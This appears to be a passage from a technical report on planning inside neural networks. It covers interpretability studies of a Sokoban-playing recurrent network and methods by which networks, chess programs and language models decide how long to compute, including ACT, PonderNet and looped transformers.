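In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there. Other mistakes are harder to notice. For example, a box on a target at the mouth of a corridor may keep the player from reaching a second box at the far end, which loses the level many moves before the player needs that box.

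Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network they called DRC ("deep repeated ConvLSTM") on Sokoban levels with four boxes. Its usual version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Every layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The filters combine a square with its immediate neighbours, so detailed information spreads about one square per layer.

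DeepMind's researchers gave the network no planner and no model of the rules. Training made moves more likely if they led to more reward than expected. A second output, the value estimate, supplies that expectation during training but doesn't choose moves.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN with a built-in planning tree, solved 57%. Guez and colleagues made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start, which raised its success on harder levels by about 5%. Later papers call these forced pauses thinking steps.

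### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside a DRC network they had trained themselves. They guessed that the network would store the plan square by square, so they trained probes to read the direction from which the player will next step onto each square, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever.

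For each square, the probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, but they did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, their predictions for individual squares formed routes from boxes to targets.

Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew in a single tick. The network also revised its routes. In one level, it routed a box down a corridor where the box would have blocked the player's way to another box, then switched to a longer route. In another, it sent two boxes to the same target before finding a different target for one of them. It even planned routes on boards from which the researchers had removed the player.

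Bush and colleagues tested whether these routes control behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's activity to mark the short route's squares as "never" and the start of the long route as the next step. When they changed the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of the levels. In levels where the choice was which route to push a box along, the player chose the long one in 80.6%. Changes based on random probes succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

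### A horizon that moves with extra steps

The same researchers built levels with a corridor like the one described above. A box stands next to a target at the corridor's entrance. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but seals off another box and target at the far end, so the player has to push the first box out of the way. The table shows how many thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half of the levels.

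| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

Each extra step let the network handle a corridor about four squares longer. The probes showed that this was because, during the pause, a route extended from the far end of the corridor toward the entrance. Once the route reached the entrance, the network changed its first push.

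In a similar set of 200 levels, the network solved none without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. It also solved many without thinking steps when the researchers directly edited its activity to represent the move into the corridor.

This is a horizon error, and the best evidence so far in this report of one inside a network. It resembles Berliner's examples of programs that take a gain too early, because the decisive consequence lies just past what the network has worked out. Longer corridors also make a board less familiar to the network, but that alone wouldn't explain why a few more steps on the same board fix the mistake.

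### Walking in circles

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained another copy of the network, with 1.29 million weights, in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They tested it on 50,000 levels of medium difficulty. It solved 76.6% of them without thinking steps and 81.3% with six, which worked better than any other number they tried. In the levels it solved only with thinking steps, it placed the first three boxes later than it had without them, and the fourth earlier. Without thinking steps, it had apparently pushed boxes too hastily and made the level unsolvable.

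The network also creates its own pauses by sometimes moving the player in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers the score by 0.1 points. Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most damage.

Several results suggest that the circling gives the network time to plan:

- Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the player then made exactly the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
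- On hard levels, the probe's predictions of box moves scored 51% at the start of a circle, against 68% at comparable times without one. They then improved faster during the circle, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60.
- In new training runs, the researchers let the player stand still and made this cheaper than walking. The cheaper it was, the more the player stood still instead of circling, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

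Finishing a level earns 10 points and each step loses 0.1, so a six-step pause is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about 6 percentage points, leaving aside any effect on the rest of the solution. On medium levels the average increase is less than 5 percentage points, so pausing in every level would be a poor policy, but pausing only in levels where it helps enough can increase the reward.

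This doesn't mean the network represents a decision to wait. A probe trained to detect circling scored only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. Some circles may also be accidental, since their effect on the plan overlaps with that of ordinary steps.

### How routes grow, compete and disappear

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then reverse-engineered the network from its weights and found they could read the plan directly from individual channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the player will push a box on that square to the right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels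 still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

The planning process has five parts:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the player start short path segments beside them.
2. Other filters extend each segment by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Those that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.
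3. Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative numbers that stop the extension.
4. If a segment runs into a wall, the same filters carry negative numbers back along it. This weakens the failed segment and lets another one grow from an earlier square.
5. Where segments point a box in different directions on the same square, their channels suppress one another until the strongest is left.

The fourth part is a form of backtracking. In one large level, a path growing back from the target went straight through a junction, then turned and hit a wall. Negative numbers then travelled back towards the junction, and the path took the other branch. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

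Taufeeque and colleagues tested the fifth part on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, a slight lead for one route grew until the other disappeared, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the two directions. This competition applies only to moves planned for the near future. Separate long-term channels store later moves, so two boxes can pass through the same square at different times. The researchers also found path channels, extension filters and signs of this competition in four other training runs.

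### Whether anything acts as an evaluation function

The numbers in the path channels serve partly as an evaluation function. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network follows the segment with the higher number. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a Q function, which estimates the value of taking a given action in a given state. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues more loosely call them "sort of a value function".

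The path channels differ from a true value in that they don't record path length. Each step reduces the score, so a true value would be lower for a longer path. The network normally picks short paths because they are the first to connect a box to a target.

To separate the effect of speed from that of length, the researchers started the network with two partial plans, one for a 13-square path and one for a seven-square path. When each plan was missing two squares, the network chose the longer path, whose signal was stronger when it arrived. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter path two, the network chose the shorter path.

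The network doesn't seem to compare plans using the value estimate from training. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues could predict this estimate almost perfectly from the network's overall activity, but found no sign of separate values for competing plans. They think the estimate mostly reflects the number of squares the player still has to cross.

The network has a local score for path segments, but nobody has found an evaluator that judges the position at the end of a line of moves. It is therefore unclear where a blind spot like KataGo's would arise in this mechanism, although the local score can still be systematically wrong.

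Taufeeque and colleagues say the network is a learned optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, and that its internal value differs harmlessly from the training reward. The network does develop alternatives and select among them, but it fits the definition only loosely, because it selects partly by which path connects first and nobody has shown it comparing the scores of complete plans. Its preference for paths that connect quickly is a mild case of an objective that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

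### Levels larger than those in training

The network trained on 10×10 boards, and its final layers only work at that size. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced those layers with a simple readout of the next move, which matched the original about 78% of the time on medium levels. They then tested the modified network on published puzzle collections.

| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| Within 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
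| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

These collections also vary in difficulty and number of boxes, and the readout makes mistakes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. A simpler test used a zigzag path of adjustable length. The network solved every version up to 15 by 15 and none from 16 by 16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

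The path signal fades as it travels, and on one 40-by-40 level the plan couldn't grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. A simplified model shows how this limits the network's reach. If the signal keeps a fraction λ of its strength at each square, then after *k* squares its strength is

$$
a_k=\lambda^k a_0
$$

If λ were 0.8, a value invented for illustration, 11% of the signal would remain after ten squares. Multiplying λ by 1.2 would raise that to 66%. Multiplying λ by 1.4 would make it larger than 1, so the signal would grow and wrong paths would become hard to erase.

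The real network isn't this simple, but it behaved similarly. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update its plan by 1.2, it solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, its plan for a 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and could no longer backtrack, and activity elsewhere became chaotic.

The zigzag failures come from limited reach, as in the corridors, but this limit depends on distance, and extra steps don't extend it. They are horizon errors only in a broad sense, because the network can't complete the path, rather than preferring a nearby gain to a distant loss. The loop at 1.4 occurs because the altered weights have broken the process that removes bad paths, so it isn't a horizon error, and it isn't clearly an evaluator error either.

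### Plans that settle on the wrong path

The unaltered network can also stick to a poor plan. Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through some levels, opening a shorter route for a box. The network switched to the new route in three of the five examples they show and kept the old one in the other two. They suspect that it treats some plans as complete and stops searching.

The mechanism found later offers a more specific explanation, in which a connected path suppresses its rivals and a new path gains no advantage from being shorter. If that is what happened, these cases are closer to evaluator errors, because the local score leaves out path length. Limited lookahead is a less likely cause, since the new routes were short.

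In another level, the network alternated indefinitely between two boxes, pushing one onto a target and then removing it to make room for the other. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compare this to a known weakness of planning programs that handle each goal separately, and report that such cases are rare. The failure seems to lie in coordinating the two plans, rather than in the search horizon or the value assigned to either path.

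### Levels lost after more thinking

Extra thinking steps don't help on every level. With six of them, the network solved 6.87% of all medium levels after failing them without the extra steps, but it failed another 2.23% that it had previously solved. On a further 5.26%, it still found a solution but earned less reward. In the published collections, the network solved one level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, and it needed 128 to solve another.

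On individual levels this looks like lookahead pathology, but on average the first six steps clearly help. Some of the losses may be close to chance. Taufeeque and colleagues note that moving the player one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason, so almost any disturbance should turn a few successes into failures.

Long pauses may do more specific harm, since the original network never had to stand still in training. On some of the boards without a player, it formed a plan and then lost it after many steps. Losing a good plan would be neither a horizon error nor an evaluator error. These lost plans alone don't rule out that the pause instead leads the network to overrated plans. Measuring its value estimate on those boards would help tell the two apart.

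## Networks that decide how long to compute

Pausing helps the Sokoban network on some levels and loses points on others, so a good policy has to distinguish between them. Chess programs make a similar choice with quiescence search, which searches further only in positions where captures are pending. In adaptive computation, a network varies its number of computing steps with the input, and it learns when to stop through training instead of following a programmer's rule.

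### What another step is worth

A general rule for such choices dates from the late 1980s, when Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, gave every step of a search an expected benefit and a cost. A step has a benefit only if it might change the move. Suppose the best move so far is worth α, and a step of search would give a rival move a new value *x* with probability density *p(x)*. The expected benefit of the step is then

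$$
B=\int_{\alpha}^{\infty}(x-\alpha)\,p(x)\,dx
$$

The program keeps taking the step with the largest benefit minus cost, and moves when no step has a positive balance.

In this invented example, the best move is worth 0.50, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and the rival move's new value is normally distributed around its current estimate.

| Rival's current estimate | Standard deviation of its new value | Expected benefit | Worth the cost? |
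|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.008 | no |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.040 | yes |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00004 | no |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.006 | no |

Searching further helps most when a rival move's value is close behind the best move's and very uncertain. A pending capture is an easy-to-detect sign of that uncertainty, so quiescence search roughly follows the same rule.

The formula calculates the value of each search step as if the program would move immediately afterward. Suppose the rival move looks bad because the opponent has two replies that each limit its value to 0.40, and further search would show that both replies fail. Correcting only one of them leaves the rival at 0.40, so the formula assigns no benefit to either step and the program stops. The stopping rule therefore has its own horizon of one step. Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption doesn't hold in general, but their program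 still beat an alpha-beta search at Othello while examining far fewer positions.

A later version values the opponent's replies one at a time. Russell (2013) reports in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, written around 1990, that this version won six of eight Othello games against a six-ply alpha-beta search, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to measure playing strength, but the roughly 60-fold reduction in positions examined is unlikely to be due to chance.

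A moving character can use the same rule to decide when to stop and plan. *Metareasoning in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (O'Ceallaigh and Ruml, 2015) adds the rule to a pathfinding method that otherwise plans while the character walks. The program estimates how wrong its distance estimates have been so far, and how much a longer search would reduce that error. The character waits if the longer search is expected to save more time than it takes. The table shows the total time to reach the goal on four test maps. A*, a standard search method, plans the complete route before the first step.

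| Map | Without the rule | With the rule | Pauses | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dead ends | 5,322 | 970 | 255 | 166 |
| One long wall | 717 | 101 | 31 | 102 |
| Staggered walls | 638 | 161 | 6 | 177 |
| Many small obstacles | 2,997 | 2,997 | 1 | 29,578 |

The pause count includes each method's first search, so on the last map the program never paused after that search. It had found that waiting wouldn't help there, whereas A* spent most of its time comparing routes of nearly equal length.

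### Learning which lines to search deeper

Learning in advance which kinds of moves to search more deeply takes less time than calculating the benefit of every step. In *Learning Search Control in Adversary Games*, Björnsson and Marsland gave each type of move a weight and measured the depth of a line by adding up the weights of its moves, so a move with a weight of 0.5 counts as half a ply.

The program learns the weights from its own mistakes. If its evaluation drops sharply from one of its turns to the next, the earlier evaluation must have been wrong, and the program should have searched to the end of the line it now predicts. It ignores sudden improvements, because the opponent may have blundered. Training then looks for the weights that let the program reach the end of the missed lines while searching the fewest positions.

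Lower weights let the search reach a missed line sooner, but they also make the whole tree grow faster. If each ply multiplies the number of positions by four, searching to a line at depth 8 takes about 65,500 positions. Weights that shorten the line to depth 6 and raise the multiplier to five reduce this to about 15,600. If they raise the multiplier to seven, the search needs about 117,600 positions.

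*Learning Control of Search Extensions* (Björnsson and Marsland, 2002) tuned the search-extension weights for four kinds of move in Robert Hyatt's chess program Crafty, using 879 mostly tactical positions with known solutions. The tuned weights were 0.96 for passed-pawn advances, 0.89 for recaptures, 0.77 for forced replies to check and 0.10 for checks, the lowest value the experiment allowed. With these weights, Crafty solved 57% of the positions instead of 39% and searched 27% fewer nodes in total. But it was tuned and tested on the same positions, and tactical puzzles favour checks, so the gain in ordinary games may well be smaller.

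Tsuruoka, Yokoyama and Chikayama (2002), in *Game-Tree Search Algorithm Based on Realization Probability*, took their weights from human play instead, using 600 professional shogi games to calculate how often players chose each type of move when it was available. Their program multiplies these probabilities along a line and stops when the product falls below a threshold. The most profitable recaptures have a probability of 89%, while captures that lose material have a probability of 2%. With a threshold of 1 in 2,048, the program could follow about 65 of those recaptures in a row but would stop at the second losing capture.

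This caused a new horizon effect. The search ended lines with unusual moves early, before reaching the refutation, so bad moves looked good because professionals hardly ever play them. Tsuruoka and colleagues corrected this by searching again whenever a move beat the current best, treating its probability as 50%. The finished program won 71% of its games against a conventional version with equal time, and 55% with half the time. The correction works because it applies to any move that would change the decision, however rare the move is.

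*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) keeps the outline of Monte Carlo tree search and the exact rules of the game, but trains neural networks to choose which line to explore, what to record about each position and how to combine the records. To train the network that chooses lines, the researchers credited each simulation with the reductions in the final answer's error that followed it. Counting only the immediate reduction corresponds to Russell and Wefald's assumption that each step is the last. Giving later reductions partial weight worked better than counting them in full, because it made the training signal less noisy.

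With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of its Sokoban levels. Ordinary MCTS with a learned value network solved about 30%, and a version that also had a learned policy solved about 65%. MCTSnet had learned from the moves of a search with about 2,000 simulations, so part of its lead may come from imitating a much stronger search. It learned where to search, but it didn't learn when to stop because the researchers fixed the number of simulations.

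### How a network learns to halt

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the network control over stopping. His method, ACT for short, works like this for each input:

1. The network updates its internal state and produces a provisional answer.
2. A halting unit reads the state and gives a number between 0 and 1.
3. The network adds this number to those from earlier steps. If the total is below 0.99, it returns to step 1.
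4. Otherwise it stops. The halting numbers become the weights of the provisional answers, except that the last answer gets whatever weight brings the total to 1.
5. The output is the weighted average of all the provisional answers.

If the halting numbers are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the network stops after three steps, and the answers get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

Left alone, the network would compute for as long as possible. Training therefore adds a charge for time to the usual error *L*:

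$$
\hat L = L+\tau\,(N+R)
$$

Here *N* is the number of steps, *R* is the weight of the last answer, and τ sets how heavily computation is penalized. In the example, *N* + *R* is 3.6. The penalty jumps whenever the number of steps changes. Training ignores these jumps by treating *N* as fixed, and lowers the penalty by reducing *R*.

Graves first tried penalizing the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to keep the penalty low without stopping early. They put almost all the halting probability on the first step, continued computing, and made the last answer so large that it dominated the average despite its tiny weight.

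In one test, parity, the network had to decide whether a list contained an odd number of ones. Without ACT, a simple network was wrong almost 40% of the time, not much better than guessing. With τ at 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%, and the more successful networks took more steps for longer lists. When τ was too high, the networks took about the same number of steps however long the list was, and the error rose steeply as lists got longer. These networks stopped too soon on the hard cases, even though training had included many such cases.

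Graves also trained networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. The networks took extra steps at the spaces between words and at punctuation, but not inside two random identification numbers, where the next digit was just as hard to predict. Halting based on the value of computation would do the same, since extra steps can't help predict a random digit. The number of steps therefore did not simply track uncertainty.

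Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed the meaning of the halting number. In their version, λ<sub>*n*</sub> is the probability of stopping at step *n* if the network hasn't stopped before, so the overall probability of stopping there is

$$
p_n=\lambda_n\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j)
$$

With the same three numbers as before, the network stops after one step with probability 0.10, after two with 0.27 and after three with 0.44. It continues past the third step with probability 0.19. The output is the answer from the step where it stops, not an average.

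The training loss combines the average error over all possible stopping points with a penalty for departing from a preset distribution of stopping times. It does not penalize computation time directly. The preset distribution gives every number of steps some probability, which keeps the network exploring longer and shorter computations during training. In one test, the preset distribution had a mean of ten steps, but the network settled on about three.

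PonderNet also did well on problems harder than those it was trained on. Banino and colleagues trained it on parity with 1 to 48 relevant elements and tested it on 49 to 96. In the test it used about five steps, nearly twice the usual number, and was almost always right, while ACT did no better than chance.

### When more steps ruin the answer

A network can also run too long. *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) gives a small example in which a network using ACT would have classified a sentence about a bird on a line correctly after one step, but kept computing and misclassified it.

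Mazes and prefix sums show the effect more systematically. In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of bits and outputs a 1 at each position where the number of ones so far is odd and a 0 where it is even, so 1011 becomes 1101. Longer strings need more sequential operations, as larger mazes do. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on easy problems and then ran them for more steps on harder ones. The extra steps helped on both tasks and on chess puzzles. These networks had no halting unit, so the researchers took the answer from the step where the network's confidence was highest.

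This worked only up to a point. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that with many more steps such networks reached a good answer and then destroyed it, which they called overthinking. They made two changes to prevent it:

- The network receives the original problem again at every step, so that it can't lose the problem while working on it.
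- During training, the network often starts from a state that it has reached after a random number of steps, and has to improve the answer from there. It can't rely on knowing which step it is at, so it has to learn an operation that it can safely repeat.

Networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes then solved 59-by-59 mazes, and even many of 201 by 201.

Overthinking of this kind looks like lookahead pathology, since longer computation gives a worse decision, but the cause is different. A maze network drifts into states that its training never covered, and the remedies work by preventing this drift. It doesn't choose the highest of many noisy scores, as a verifier-guided search does. A drop in accuracy with longer computation therefore doesn't show by itself that a network is selecting plans whose scores are too high.

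The same problem appeared in looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained them on problems shorter than 20 symbols and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60. For each problem, they recorded whether the answer was right at one or more of the loop counts they checked, and whether it was right at the count chosen by the stopping rule. The difference between the two accuracies measures the accuracy lost by stopping at the wrong time.

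| Loops used in training | Binary addition: right at some depth | Right at the chosen depth | Copying: right at some depth | Right at the chosen depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 62.3% | 33.0% |
| One per symbol | 22.1% | 14.3% | 68.7% | 43.8% |
| One per symbol, varied by up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 55.9% | 54.4% |
| Learned halting | 45.0% | 39.2% | 43.2% | 41.3% |

Varying the number of loops at random nearly eliminated the gap, much as random starting points helped with the mazes. This required the network to give compatible answers at neighbouring depths, so the exact stopping point mattered less. Learned halting was the best method for addition but, by the first measure, the worst for copying, where it had learned a stable computation that was often wrong.

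The larger loss on addition had little to do with stopping. For 55% of the longer sums, none of the depths that Kuo and colleagues checked gave the right answer, even with learned halting. *DART* (2026), a training method for the same kind of generalisation, leaves out halting and attributes the failure to generalise to the fact that a network could learn many more wrong solutions than right ones.

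### Language models that set their own depth

Ordinary language models use the same number of layers for every token (a word or part of one). In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that repeats a block of layers and can vary the number of repetitions from token to token. The model can stop when another repetition hardly changes its probabilities for the next token, without using a halting unit.

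Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025) trained a gate to decide whether to run another pass. The gate learned to continue where another pass had reduced the prediction error by more than a small threshold. This is close to Russell and Wefald's rule, with prediction error in place of the value of a move. They trained their models with four passes, and accuracy generally declined when the models ran for more.

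Reasoning models set their own depth by varying how much they write before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on several kinds of task, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to use those details in their answers.

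The opposite error may also occur. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested early-2025 reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but wrote less near the size at which they began to fail almost completely, even though they had plenty of tokens left. On easy puzzles, they often found the correct solution early but went on to explore wrong ones.

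Writing less on the hardest puzzles isn't necessarily a mistake. If a model has almost no chance of success, more thought has little expected benefit, so under the rule it should stop. A Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model may also stop because the answer is so long to write out. To show that it stopped too early, researchers would have to make it continue and find that it then succeeded more often, as they did with the Sokoban network.

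### Where the comparison with quiescence search breaks down

Quiescence search checks the position itself for available captures. The rules of chess determine whether a capture is available, so the check is equally reliable in positions unlike any ever played. A halting unit also uses the current state of the computation, but it learns in training how to map that state to a decision to stop or continue.

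A network that learns when to halt can stop too early even if it is trained perfectly. Suppose the halting unit can't distinguish between 1,000 inputs, and another step would reduce the error by 2 points on one of them and by nothing on the rest. The average reduction is 0.002 points. If the penalty for each step is 0.01, the best policy is to stop on all 1,000, including the one that needed another step. Lowering the penalty below 0.002 would fix this case, but the network would then also take 999 useless steps for every useful one.

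The problem is worse for unfamiliar inputs, because the average did not include their gains. For example, a halting unit that relied on the same features as KataGo's value network would probably treat a doomed encircled group as settled and stop where a longer search would have been most useful. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Some networks extend their computation correctly on unfamiliar problems. PonderNet did so on parity, and *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023) reports the same for image-processing networks that use a form of ACT. In parity, a harder input has visibly more elements, so a network can learn to take more steps when there are more elements. In chess, however, a position with a deep refutation may look just like a quiet one.

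Geiping's model can stop when its answer no longer changes, which is closer to quiescence search. Beal's consistency search used the same idea, stopping wherever a direct evaluation agreed with a one-ply search. This test needs no training examples of hard cases, but it also stops the computation when the answer is stable and wrong. KataGo often predicted a win with high confidence until just before it lost the ring, so a stability test would have ended the search long before then.

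Quiescence search also has gaps, since it misses quiet threats and zugzwang. But programmers know which moves it leaves out and can add checks or other forcing moves to the ones it searches. The gaps in a learned halting rule depend on the training data, so researchers have to find them by experiment.
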